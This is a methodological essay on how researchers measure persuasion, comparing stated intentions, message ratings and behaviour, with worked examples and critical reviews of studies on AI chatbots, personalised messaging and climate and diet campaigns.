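When people say what they expect to do, they take account of habits and obstacles, so expectations are the natural choice for a forecast. Intentions are closer to what an argument is meant to change. Willingness suits actions people rarely plan, such as signing a petition when a stranger offers one. Researchers often mix the three unintentionally. For example, "I will eat no meat" can be a promise or a prediction. Asking "How likely are you to eat less meat next month?" avoids people's tendency to agree with statements, but it measures expectation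 instead of intention.

In *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of question in one survey. For repeated actions such as eating a vegetarian diet, they asked how often people intended to do them, from "Never" to "Always". For one-off actions such as installing a heat pump, the answer options ran from "Very unlikely" to "Very likely", so the question was closer to asking for a forecast.

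### What people already do

Researchers need to ask people about their current behaviour as well as their intentions. Two people may both intend to have three meat-free days next week, but if one eats meat every day and the other already has three meat-free days a week, only the first is planning a change. Researchers also need to ask what people intended before reading the argument, because some may already have decided to eat less meat.

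The control group prevents these people from biasing the average effect, but including them can make that average smaller than the effect among everyone else. Suppose 45% of those who read the health argument agree with the three-day item, compared with 35% of the control group. If 30% of each group already have three meat-free days and would agree whatever they read, the whole difference of 10 percentage points comes from the other 70%, among whom the effect is about 14 points (10 ÷ 0.7).

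Remshard and colleagues dealt with this by adding the options "I already do this and will continue to do so" and "Not Applicable", and leaving those answers out of the averages. The options are sensible, but participants chose them after the treatment, so excluding those answers can undo the random assignment. If an argument leads people with weak intentions to tick "Not Applicable", the average among the rest rises even though nobody intends to do more. This could plausibly have happened in this study, because the researchers instructed their personalised chatbot not to promote heat pumps to people who didn't own their homes. A tenant who had just talked to that chatbot might be more inclined to tick "Not Applicable" than one who had not.

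It is safer to use answers given before the treatment to decide who can take an action. All the participants had already said whether they owned a home or a car, so the data for such a check exist. If early questions about meat might reveal the study's purpose, researchers can ask them several days beforehand, among questions about sleep and exercise.

### Social approval

People may overstate an intention because it sounds good, and a control group doesn't solve this any more than it removes other demand effects.

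In *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021) show how large the gap between stated plans and reported meals can be. They compared a 20-minute documentary about the harms of eating meat and other animal products with a motivational speech. In one experiment, they asked viewers straight afterwards whether they planned to eat more or less of these foods in the coming week. Those who had seen the documentary were about 3.4 times as likely to plan a reduction as those who had seen the speech.

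In another experiment, the researchers waited 12 days and then asked people what they had eaten in the past week, in a survey presented as a different study. Those who had seen the documentary reported eating under an ounce less per week than the control group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 6 ounces less (about a burger and a half) to 5 ounces more.

These two experiments used different participants, but a third measured both intentions and reported consumption. Its participants were interested in nutrition research, and it added a pledge, goal-setting exercises and a reminder email. Intentions to cut down rose again, but reported consumption again did not fall.

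Mathur and colleagues suspect that a desire for social approval inflated the intentions viewers reported. The viewers may equally have meant what they said but then eaten the meat they already had at home. A researcher could separate the two explanations by also asking about intentions in a survey that seems to come from someone else. If the documentary still raised intentions in that survey, social approval would be a poor explanation.

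### When the question changes the behaviour

Asking people whether they intend to do something can make them more likely to do it. Psychologists call this the *question–behaviour effect*, and have reported it for blood donation and other behaviours. Questions about related feelings may work in a similar way. Conner and Norman cite experiments on sports centre use and cervical screening in which asking people how much they would regret not acting strengthened the link between their intentions and what they did.

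If the question affects both groups equally, the difference between them stays the same. The trouble comes when it works better on people who have just read a good argument. Suppose the groups later report these numbers of meat-free days:

| | Control | Health argument | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked about intentions | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Asked about intentions | 2.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 |

A researcher who asked everyone what they intended to do would report an effect of 0.5 days, although the argument on its own adds 0.2. Outside a study, most people who read a persuasive text aren't asked what they intend to do afterwards, so 0.2 is the better estimate of its effect there. An experiment that also measures behaviour should ask only a random half of each group about their intentions.

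### How well intentions predict behaviour

Most of the evidence is correlational and comes from studies that ask people what they intend to do and later find out what they did. Sheeran's 2002 review of such studies found an average correlation of 0.53, so intentions accounted for 28% of the variance in behaviour. Conner and Norman combined six later or overlapping meta-analyses, covering 465 studies, and found a correlation of 0.42, or about 18% of the variance.

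Much of this correlation comes from people carrying on as before. A vegetarian who intends to eat no meat next week, and eats none, strengthens the correlation without showing that her intention affected what she ate. In the 239 studies that took past behaviour into account, the correlation fell to 0.22, and intentions explained about 5% of the remaining differences in behaviour.

Intentions also predict behaviour better when they are stable. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions were relatively stable and 0.27 among those whose intentions shifted more. Researchers can't tell whether an intention is stable if they measure it only once, two minutes after someone reads an argument, so it is worth asking again a few days later.

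Even a strong correlation between intentions and behaviour cannot show what people will do when an argument changes their intentions. Sheeran and Webb (2016) make this point about predictors of behaviour in general in *The Intention-Behavior Gap*. People who intend to exercise may also have more free time or live near a park, and an argument can raise a busy person's intention to exercise without giving her more time or a park nearby.

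For that, researchers need experiments that raise intentions in one randomly chosen group and then compare behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, found 47 of them. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. Conner and Norman set these results beside two later reviews, by Rhodes and Dickau in 2012 and by McDermott and colleagues in 2016:

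| Review | Behaviour | Experiments | Effect on intentions | Effect on behaviour | Behaviour as a share of intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | Many kinds | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Rhodes and Dickau | Physical activity | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 33% |
| McDermott and colleagues | Physical activity and diet | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 64% |

If Sheeran's correlation of 0.53 were entirely causal, raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations would change behaviour by 0.35 (0.66 × 0.53), almost exactly the 0.36 that the experiments found. The drop from 0.66 to 0.36 therefore doesn't by itself show that intentions matter less than the correlations suggest, although people often read it that way.

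Better evidence comes from 15 further experiments in which the treatment did not significantly raise intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.07 standard deviations, but behaviour changed by 0.20. Some treatments evidently work by other routes, such as making people more confident that they can do something. The earlier experiments changed intentions by 0.59 standard deviations more than these did, and behaviour by 0.16 more, which is 0.27 for each standard deviation of intention. That is about half of what the correlation of 0.53 implies. The figure is rough because experiments were not randomly assigned to the two sets, which may have differed in other ways.

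Selection could also have exaggerated the gap. To be included, Webb and Sheeran's 47 experiments had to show a statistically significant difference in intentions, but not in behaviour. Some of them therefore qualified by chance, and their average effect on intentions, 0.66, is probably somewhat too high.

In the invented study, the health argument raised intentions by 0.27 standard deviations. Multiplying this by the lowest and highest shares in the table gives an effect on behaviour of 0.09 to 0.17 standard deviations. If the number of meat meals in a week has a standard deviation of four, people would eat about one to two fewer meat meals every three weeks on average.

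Even the bottom of that range may be too high for attempts to reduce meat consumption. Green and colleagues pooled 112 such attempts and found an average effect of 0.07. Conner and Norman's review of 87 treatments from experiments on attitudes suggests two possible reasons. Treatments meant to get people to do more of something changed behaviour more than those meant to get them to do less. Effects were also smaller for frequent actions, such as what people eat, than for infrequent ones, such as attending cancer screening.

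### Using intentions to choose between arguments

A campaign choosing between two arguments may only need to know which will change behaviour more. Ranking the arguments by people's stated intentions could give the right order even if those intentions exaggerate both effects. If one argument adds 0.6 meat-free days to people's plans and another adds 0.3, and a third of each increase happens in practice, the first still has twice the effect of the second.

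O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, tested whether one version of a message has the same persuasive advantage over another when researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The paper used 317 studies of 22 message variations, which are choices about how to write a message, such as whether to describe what people gain by acting or what they lose by not acting. O'Keefe compared outcomes within each study, so differences between studies in topic or participants could not explain a mismatch between outcomes.

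The messages' relative effectiveness was very similar across all three outcomes, and intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour. O'Keefe concludes that asking about intentions is a convenient and accurate way to test messages before a campaign.

This is compatible with the documentary experiments. Mathur and colleagues compared a persuasive film with an irrelevant one, and reported intentions greatly overstated the film's effect. O'Keefe compared persuasive messages with each other, so much of the overstatement should cancel out, unless one version makes the approved answer more obvious. For example, an argument that ends "so please eat less meat this week" could gain an advantage on intentions that it would not have on what people actually eat.

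O'Keefe's result is also about general choices, each covered by about 14 studies on average. The differences between message versions tend to be small and vary between studies, so part of the agreement may arise because the averages are all close to zero. A single experiment on two texts has far less data. In the invented study, the health argument scored 0.2 points higher on intention than the environmental one, or 0.13 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the researcher would need about 880 people per group instead of 200.

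### Experiments with language models

Some AI studies that seem to concern intentions or behaviour measure neither. *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, Karakaş and Jaeger's experiment with ChatGPT-4o, measured attitudes and beliefs, though Noels and colleagues discuss it among attempts to change what people eat. After the conversation, participants were less committed to eating meat and less convinced that it is necessary and natural, but no less convinced that it is normal and nice. People who stop believing that meat is necessary can still eat it because they enjoy it.

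In *Can AI tell good stories?*, Chu and Liu (2024) ran three experiments comparing stories from earlier research with versions by ChatGPT. According to Hölbling and colleagues, the main outcome was behavioural intention in one experiment, where 386 people reported it on a five-point scale, and support for a policy in another. The AI stories often persuaded people about as well as the human ones. When Chu and Liu labelled a story as AI-written, readers were less absorbed in it, argued against it more and were less inclined to believe what it implied. Comparing two stories shows only how persuasive they are relative to each other.

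Remshard and colleagues did include a group that got no treatment. They recruited 1,201 Americans who were already alarmed about climate change. One group talked with a version of GPT-4.1 that had information about the participant and about how much carbon different actions save. A second group talked with the ordinary model, a third searched the web and a fourth did nothing. Participants asked the questions themselves, as they might at home, which the researchers hoped would make the study's purpose less obvious. Their average intention to take high-impact actions, on a scale from 1 to 5, was:

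| Group | Average intention | Difference from no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised climate chatbot | 3.56 | +0.16 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 3.43 | +0.03 |
| Web search | 3.36 | −0.04 |
| No treatment | 3.40 | – |

The personalised chatbot did significantly better than web search (a standardised effect of 0.22). Its advantage over no treatment was 0.18 standard deviations, which just missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Users of the ordinary chatbot scored 0.03 points above people given no treatment, with a margin of error of about 0.14 either way. This gives little support to Remshard and colleagues' claim that the ordinary chatbot also increased intentions, which they base on the lack of a significant difference between its result and the personalised one's.

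The personalised chatbot also helped people rank actions by how much carbon they save, but those improvements did not explain the rise in intentions. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025) similarly reports that people who were ambivalent about eating more healthily had stronger intentions to do so after talking with language models, while their knowledge and their views of the risks and benefits stayed the same. Perhaps a conversation can help people act on what they already know. But stated intentions could also rise on their own if participants were being agreeable, and neither result includes data on later behaviour that could settle the matter.

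A study of similar size found almost no effect on people's intentions. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025, *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*) tried to get 1,129 Americans to use less single-use plastic and live more sustainably. Participants read a persuasive text or talked with a chatbot, which in some cases asked about their lives and adapted its messages. The researchers then ran the same experiment on language models, which played either the real participants, using their personal details ("simulated" participants), or invented people ("synthetic" participants).

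Participants answered four questions about how likely they were to behave more sustainably, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. After the chat without personalisation, human participants' intentions rose by about 0.007, which is roughly 0.03 points on the original five-point scale. The simulated participants' intentions rose by 0.107 and the synthetic participants' by 0.187, which are 15 and 27 times the human increase.

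The models also reported using less plastic after the conversation than before it. People's reports barely changed, as expected, since they had had no time to change their habits. Researchers who rely on simulated participants could use a question like this as a check, since any sizeable change in the answer must be an error.

Among the real participants, one approach, a personalised chatbot that asked people to imagine their future selves, raised intentions by a small but statistically significant amount (a coefficient of 0.08, *p* = 0.04). With 12 versions of the treatment and nine outcomes, a few results this strong would turn up by chance.

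Doudkin and colleagues had also used simulated participants to choose which strategies the real people saw. They tested seven strategies in 15,000 simulated interactions and kept the four that did best. Presenting scientific information was one of the three they dropped. In the British political experiments, AI was more persuasive when instructed to use facts and evidence than when given any other strategy. The simulations may therefore have screened out the approach most likely to work, although politics and plastic are different subjects.

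Mixing simulated and real participants can mislead later researchers too. Remshard and colleagues cite this experiment as a sign that personalised chatbots can lower people's intentions. That result comes from an analysis that pooled all three kinds of participant, and about two-thirds of the participants were language models. When Doudkin and colleagues analysed the people separately, personalisation made almost no difference.

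## Whether ratings, attitudes and intentions pick the same argument

In the invented study, the environmental argument got the best ratings but had the smallest effect on intentions. Suppose that in the same data, people who rated their argument higher also stated stronger intentions, with a correlation of 0.35. The two results don't conflict, because 0.35 is a person-level correlation. A campaign choosing between arguments needs the argument-level correlation, which compares the arguments' averages instead of individual people's answers.

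The three arguments had ratings of 4.8, 5.1 and 4.5 and effects of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, so the argument-level correlation is −0.5. This is very weak evidence, because three arguments can be ranked in only six orders, and even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six.

### Opposite answers from the same twelve people

In 2019, O'Keefe invented scores for twelve people to show how much the two correlations can differ. Four people read each argument. The first number in each pair is the person's rating, and the second is an outcome such as attitude or intention.

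| Argument | Scores of the four readers | Average rating | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (52, 48), (62, 58), (72, 68), (82, 78) | 67 | 63 |
| B | (50, 50), (60, 60), (70, 70), (80, 80) | 65 | 65 |
| C | (78, 82), (68, 72), (58, 62), (48, 52) | 63 | 67 |

Across the twelve people, ratings and outcomes correlate at 0.96. But the arguments rank A, B, C by rating and C, B, A by outcome, so a campaign that chose the highest-rated argument would pick the least persuasive of the three.

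This happens because people differ far more than arguments do. Among the readers of any one argument, scores spread over 30 points and the two measures rise together. The arguments' averages differ by at most 4 points, and arguments with higher average ratings have lower average outcomes. To calculate the correlation, a researcher multiplies each person's distance from the average rating by their distance from the average outcome and adds up the results. Differences between readers of the same argument contribute 1,500 to this sum and differences between arguments contribute −32, so the reversed order of the arguments barely lowers the total, which is 1,468.

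O'Keefe (2024), in *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses*, uses the term *atomistic fallacy* for drawing conclusions about groups, such as the readers of each argument, from correlations between individuals. O'Keefe finds this fallacy throughout communication research and illustrates the problem with data from J. Xu's research on charity appeals. People who felt more shame had stronger intentions to donate, but appeals that aroused more shame did not produce stronger intentions.

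O'Keefe made this mistake in a 2018 review, treating a strong correlation across people as a sign that ratings would rank messages correctly, and later called that reasoning "simply wrong". The made-up scores show only that the two correlations can differ, and real data are needed to tell whether they usually do.

### Evidence on people

The most cited figure comes from *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007), which combined 40 results and found an average correlation of 0.41 between ratings and attitudes. This figure is corrected for random error, so the correlation in the raw answers was lower. If both measures had a reliability of 0.80, for example, it would have been about 0.33.

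Correlations with later outcomes are weaker. Noar, Barker, Bell and Yzer combined six studies that followed smokers over time, and found that ratings of anti-smoking messages correlated at 0.26 with later intentions to quit and at 0.20 with attempts to quit or similar behaviour. Noar (2023) reports similar figures for a scale teenagers used to rate adverts against vaping and smoking. Teenagers who gave higher ratings had more negative attitudes to vaping and smoking and were less open to trying them, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.37. A single question performed about as well as the three-question version.

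Dillard, Weber and Vail concluded from their result that ratings are useful for developing campaigns. Their correlation shows that ratings are related to attitudes, so ratings aren't just noise. But it is a person-level correlation, and the same correlation among O'Keefe's twelve people is much higher.

### Why answers from the same person go together

Some people tend to pick higher numbers on a scale than others do, which is one reason ratings and intentions correlate even when an argument changes nobody's mind. Researchers call this *shared-method bias* because it comes from how they ask the questions, such as putting both on the same scale in the same sitting.

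Prior agreement has a similar effect. A woman who already plans to eat less meat will probably find an argument for doing so convincing, and will state a strong intention because she had one before reading. The gap between vaccinated and unvaccinated readers in the experiment by Karinshak et al. is an example, and O'Keefe lists many others. People who had received the HPV vaccine gave higher ratings to messages promoting it than unvaccinated people did, and smokers who already planned to quit rated anti-smoking adverts higher than smokers who didn't.

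These causes can easily produce a correlation of the usual size. Suppose that habits of using the scale account for 10% of the variation in both answers, and that prior agreement accounts for 10% of the variation in ratings and 40% in intentions. If the causes are unrelated to each other, each adds the square root of the product of its two shares:

$$r = \sqrt{0.10 \times 0.10} + \sqrt{0.10 \times 0.40} = 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30$$

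The argument itself has done nothing in this example.

Finally, a reader may feel generally convinced and answer every question accordingly. If she has just called an argument very persuasive, it would feel odd to say that she will go on eating as before. Such answers are harder to dismiss as errors, because sometimes she really has changed her mind. But the feeling may depend more on her mood or how easily she is impressed than on which of the three arguments she read.

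A trial in Vermont found the pattern we would expect if people rate messages highly because they already agree with them. In *Effects of Vaping Prevention Messages on Electronic Vapor Product Beliefs*, researchers randomly assigned 569 adults aged 18 to 24 to see eight messages about vaping or eight about sun safety. The vaping messages had no detectable effect on beliefs, perceived harms or behaviour. Yet among the people who saw them, those who rated them higher had lower odds, a month later, of intending to try cigarettes. This is weak evidence, because the analysis was exploratory and cigarettes were not the main subject of the messages. The simplest explanation is that people who already had no interest in smoking rated the messages higher.

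In *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, Dillard, Shen and colleagues (2007) used four studies to compare statistical models in which ratings lead to persuasion with models in which persuasion leads to ratings. The data favoured the models in which ratings come first, and a small experiment with 119 people and two public service announcements also supported that order. The model comparisons are less decisive than they sound, because if a researcher measures two things at one time, both directions predict the same correlation between them. Any preference for one direction then depends on the other variables in the model and the assumptions about them. Even if each person judges an argument before being persuaded by it, the better-rated argument may still persuade fewer people.

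### Whether the higher-rated argument wins

O'Keefe's 2018 review covered 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had both ratings and a measure of attitude, intention or behaviour. The higher-rated message was also the more persuasive one in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance.

Ratings may still be useful, although some people have taken this result as proof that they aren't. With 151 pairs, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the true share could be from 50% to about 66%. The interval should be somewhat wider if some pairs came from the same study. Ratings also did better when the gap between two messages was at least 0.33 standard deviations or was statistically significant. In those cases, the higher-rated message won 64% to 67% of the time, which is better than chance.

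The 58% also understates how often ratings identify the better message, because the worse message would sometimes have come out ahead in the studies by chance. The reviews summarised in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* typically found that two versions of a message differ by a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. With a difference of that size and 50 people reading each version, the better one will come out ahead in only 84% of experiments. Ratings that always identified the better message would therefore match the experimental result 84% of the time, and ratings that match it 58% of the time would identify the better message roughly 62% of the time, which is still a weak basis for a campaign's decisions.

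In the review, the average rank correlation between ratings and persuasive effects was −0.05 across 35 studies, which is less encouraging than the 58% figure. If ratings identify the more persuasive message in 58% of pairs, the correlation would normally be positive. The two results may conflict because the average correlation gives every study equal weight, while a study of six messages adds 15 pairs to the 58% figure and a study of two adds only one.

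Pink, Stagnaro and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, used ratings to choose messages, as a campaign would. Early in the Covid pandemic, they had 1,596 people rate 56 short messages about staying at home. Each person rated ten messages on three 1-to-9 scales. The researchers then tested four of the best-rated messages in an experiment with 1,627 people who were not fully following public health advice. Some read one of the four, some read a standard public health message, and some read nothing. Everyone then said how often they intended to take precautions such as wearing a mask.

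| Message | Lead over the standard message in ratings | Effect on intentions, compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers' sacrifices | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Hospitals running out of capacity | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| A 26-year-old on a ventilator | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Protecting the vulnerable | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Standard message | – | 0.11 |

The effects are measured on the researchers' index of intentions and have standard errors of about 0.05. The top-rated message had the smallest effect of the five, and none of the four chosen messages did significantly better than the standard one. In two further experiments, no message consistently beat the standard one.

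Ratings failed to find an outstanding message here, but this doesn't show that they rank messages backwards. The rank correlation in the table is about −0.2. When Pink and colleagues compared the messages with the standard one and left out people who had spent less than two seconds reading, the order of the effects changed and the rank correlation became 0.3. With only five messages and such similar effects, we can't tell how well ratings rank messages. The researchers tested no messages from the bottom of the list, so ratings might still have been useful for weeding out bad ones.

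The ratings were partly due to luck. Pink and colleagues collected them in two rounds, and the five messages that did best overall beat the standard message by an average of 0.47 points in the first round but 0.19 in the second. Some of the fall may be because the second round included only people who were not following the advice closely. Regression to the mean probably explains much of the rest.

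### The replies and the vaping trial

O'Keefe's 2018 review drew three replies in the same journal. In one, Cappella defended ratings as a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. However, reliability and efficiency are useful only if ratings measure persuasive effect.

Noar, Barker and Yzer raised a stronger objection when they pointed out that the studies differed widely in their questions and designs, and they called for more research. An earlier review by Noar and colleagues had counted 126 different rating measures in 75 studies of tobacco messages. Averaging over so many measures could hide a few good ones, and questions about a message's effect on the reader predicted smokers' behaviour better than questions about the message itself. This is a reason to test particular questions at the argument level, but it isn't evidence that any of them would pass.

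*Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns* (Davis and Duke, 2018) appeals to the success of campaigns outside the laboratory. But a successful campaign with highly rated adverts doesn't show that ratings picked the right ones, because the rejected adverts were never broadcast and might have worked just as well.

People who defend ratings now often cite a randomised trial with 1,514 American teenagers. The teenagers watched three videos at each of three visits, answered questions each time, and reported their openness to vaping again at a fourth visit. The main result was that adverts from The Real Cost, a US government campaign, made teenagers less open to vaping than control videos did (Noar, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2022, *Impact of Vaping Prevention Advertisements on US Adolescents*). *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual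 message effectiveness* (Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2024) then compared the teenagers' ratings with the videos' actual effects.

The adverts got higher ratings than the control videos at the first visit, and higher ratings predicted less openness to vaping at every visit. Ma and colleagues ran a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. Ratings of the adverts' effect on the viewer accounted for the whole difference in openness to vaping (coefficient −0.30), while ratings of the adverts themselves accounted for only a small part (−0.04).

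The trial avoids some of the weaknesses of earlier studies because it had random assignment, a control group and outcomes measured weeks after the first ratings. But it hardly tests whether ratings can be used to choose between arguments. According to *Effectiveness of vaping prevention campaign messages on cognitive and behaviorally proximal outcomes*, the control videos showed black text on a white screen while a narrator talked about definitions and farming practices. Anyone could predict without ratings that a professional anti-vaping advert will put more teenagers off vaping than a video about farming. The adverts formed two groups, one about health and one about addiction, so comparing them would have given only one pair to test.

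The mediation analysis can't supply the missing evidence, because the researchers randomised the videos, not the ratings. A teenager who has lost interest in vaping after an advert will naturally agree that it discourages him from vaping, so his rating may reflect the effect rather than cause it. If so, the rating would account for the whole effect much as a second question about openness to vaping would.

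*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) presents the trial as evidence against critics such as O'Keefe. The trial supports the narrower claim that ratings can distinguish persuasion from no persuasion. It does not refute O'Keefe's objection, which concerns messages that all try to persuade.

There is evidence that intentions usually pick the same argument as behaviour, and no comparable body of evidence for ratings. Researchers who use intentions in place of behaviour often cite the correlation between the two across people, and O'Keefe's criticism applies equally to that correlation. But O'Keefe's 2021 study compared message versions, and the versions that did better on attitudes and intentions were mostly the ones that did better on behaviour.

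### Testing ratings on the meat study

A larger version of the invented study could test whether ratings pick the right argument, if one group of people rated the arguments and another stated their intentions. Suppose the language model writes 60 arguments, 20 on each theme. Software assigns 6,000 people to read one argument each, with 100 readers per argument, and another 400 to read the text about mustard. All 6,400 state their intentions without rating anything. A separate group of 1,200 people rate five arguments each, which gives 100 ratings per argument.

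Using separate raters for the two questions matters because readers are assigned to arguments by chance. If the health argument happens to get more readers who tend to give high scores, both its average rating and its average intention will be too high. Suppose the arguments' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.3 points on ratings and 0.2 on intentions, and are unrelated. If the same people answer both questions, with a correlation of 0.35 between their answers, these chance differences alone produce an argument-level correlation of about 0.22 with 20 readers per argument, and 0.05 with 200. With separate raters, the correlation is zero on average, regardless of the number of readers.

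The usual tool for such data is a *multilevel model*, which treats people as grouped within arguments. If the same people give both answers, the model needs two terms for the rating:

$$\text{intention}_{ij} = a + b_P(\text{rating}_{ij} - \text{average}_j) + b_A \times \text{average}_j + u_j + e_{ij}$$

Here *i* is a person, *j* is the argument that person read, and average*ⱼ* is that argument's average rating. The coefficient *b*ₚ compares people who read the same argument, and *b*ₐ compares arguments. The term *uⱼ* covers whatever else makes argument *j* more or less persuasive, and *eᵢⱼ* covers everything specific to the person.

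For O'Keefe's twelve people, *b*ₚ is exactly 1 and *b*ₐ is exactly −1. An ordinary regression that included the rating only once would give a coefficient of 0.96, and the researcher would not see that the arguments were in reverse order. A multilevel model with one rating term has the same problem, since it blends the two comparisons. O'Keefe warns that using a multilevel model does not by itself prevent researchers from drawing conclusions at the wrong level.

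The model is simpler when one group rates the arguments and another states intentions. The term with *b*ₚ disappears because nobody who states an intention has given a rating, and the researcher uses each argument's average rating from the other group. The researcher should also check whether ratings predict intentions among arguments on the same theme. Ratings might predict intentions overall only because people prefer health arguments in general, in which case they wouldn't help in choosing between two health arguments.

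Random error will still make the relationship look weaker than it is. With 100 people per argument, the averages have reliabilities of about 0.80 for ratings and 0.64 for intentions. By the attenuation formula, a true correlation of 0.50 would then appear as about 0.36. With 60 arguments, the standard error is about 0.13, so the study would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the correlation.

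The researcher can then calculate how much choosing by rating helps. If effects and ratings both follow a bell curve, picking the more effective argument in 58% of pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. With that correlation, the top-rated of 60 arguments would on average raise intentions by 0.12 points more than an argument picked at random (0.25 × 2.3 × 0.2, where the best of 60 usually lies 2.3 standard deviations above the average and 0.2 is the standard deviation of the effects). Ratings that predicted effects perfectly would gain 0.46 points. When the average argument has an effect of 0.3 points, an extra 0.12 is worth having if ratings are cheap, but a campaign that can afford it should test the top ten or so against each other on intentions or behaviour.

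### Labels that name an AI author

The same problem arises when researchers compare conditions instead of arguments. Labelling a text as AI-written leaves the text itself unchanged, so it is a good way to test whether ratings change with factors that don't affect how much the text persuades people.

Teigen and colleagues found that people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) measured attitudes and found that labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. Perhaps people give AI-written arguments lower ratings when asked to judge them, but still take in the information. Chu and Liu found that readers argued more against stories labelled as AI-written, which suggests that labels can matter more for some kinds of text.

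The choice of measure may not explain why the two results differ, because the experiments also used different texts and participants. A single experiment could settle this by randomly assigning both the label and whether each person gives a rating or reports their attitude. It should also check that people noticed the label, because if half of them missed it, a real effect would look half its size. *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements* checked this by asking participants at the end whether the adverts had been labelled as made with AI, by the World Health Organization, by both, or not at all.

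If labelling an argument as AI-written lowers its ratings by half a point but doesn't change its persuasive effect, a study that uses ratings to compare labelled AI and human arguments will make the AI seem less persuasive than it is.

### Messages adapted to the reader

Much of the evidence for personalised AI persuasion comes from ratings. Simchon and colleagues asked people to rate political adverts matched to their personality, and justified using ratings by citing a meta-analysis that linked them to attitudes and intentions. Carrella and colleagues took the same approach in three studies with 1,767 people in total. They selected people high or low in the personality trait openness to experience, and used a language model to estimate which of 1,552 Facebook adverts would appeal to each type. People rated the matched adverts as more persuasive, and a pop-up warning that an advert seemed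 tailored to them made no meaningful difference.

The questions included "Overall, I like this ad" and whether the person would click on the link. Carrella and colleagues argue that these make the scale more trustworthy, because attitudes and intentions are good guides to which message persuades. But liking an advert is an attitude to the advert, not to the party or policy it promotes, and clicking a link is very different from changing a vote. The result is convincing evidence that people prefer adverts written in a style that suits them. When Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitude change in conversations with AI, personal information added only 0.4 points. Their method of personalisation was different, so both results could be right, but ratings alone would make tailoring look much more effective.

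The finding about warnings is limited in the same way, because a warning might make people more resistant to an advert's message without changing how well written they find it.

Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adapt messages to readers' psychological profiles, then asked people how persuasive they found the messages and how much money they would offer for what was being sold. An offer is about the product rather than the advert, so if tailoring raises ratings but not offers, people probably enjoy the advert more without wanting the product more. However, a hypothetical offer is closer to an intention than to a purchase, because people don't have to pay it.

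### A chatbot that reads the pulse

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured both ratings and attitude change in *Sensed but Not Told*, an experiment with 24 people. Each participant wore a virtual reality headset and had four spoken conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against opinions they had chosen from a list. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about this only after the first two conversations.

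Before they knew, they rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 on average when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, their opinions also moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the data (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). The version with the data was therefore more persuasive on both measures, although the evidence on attitudes is thin.

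Ratings and attitude change seem to respond differently to disclosure. After the participants learned about the sensors, ratings fell sharply and the advantage of the version with the data shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but attitude change showed no such drop. This resembles the pattern with AI labels, where knowing more about the persuader affects people's judgement of it but not their opinion on the issue.

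Disclosure always came halfway through, so something else about the later conversations, such as boredom or the choice of topics, could have lowered the ratings. A study of 24 people could also easily miss a fall of half a point in attitude change, since its estimate for the sensors is uncertain by about half a point either way. The experiment doesn't show that the body data made the chatbot more persuasive, because the version without the data also lacked the instructions to adapt its tone. With the data, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more statements, which alone may have made it sound more convincing.

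In an interview afterwards, one participant said the chatbot had not changed their mind because they already held a very strong opinion, but added, "I actually thought the points it made were quite valid." That person could honestly have rated the argument highly and reported no change in attitude.

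## Measuring what people do

Participants can call an argument convincing, or say they plan to act on it, without giving anything up. If they sign a real petition, they give up some privacy, and if they donate to charity, they give up money. Researchers can rarely observe what people do after an online study, so those who want evidence of behaviour look for something participants can do during it.

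### Actions that fit in an online experiment

The table lists five actions that researchers have used in experiments on AI persuasion.

| Action | Cost to the participant | What it is reasonable evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a real petition | Name, email address, a minute or two | Other small political acts |
| Giving away part of a bonus | Money, from pennies to a few pounds | Small gifts to the same cause |
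| Redirecting a donation | Nothing, as the money isn't theirs to keep | A preference between charities |
| Clicking repeatedly to raise money | Time and boredom | Small efforts for a cause |
| Writing a social media post | A few minutes, and reputation if they publish it | What people would say in public |

The researcher in the meat study couldn't use any of these to find out what people eat, because someone can sign a petition for a meat-free day and still eat meat. Letting participants choose between a voucher for a vegetarian meal and one for a meal with meat would come closer, although a single choice is weak evidence of what they will eat next month.

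Researchers have to match the money or effort an action requires to the sample, because an action that nearly everyone or almost no one takes leaves little room for an effect. People may also give away a bonus more freely than their savings, because they have had the bonus for only a few minutes.

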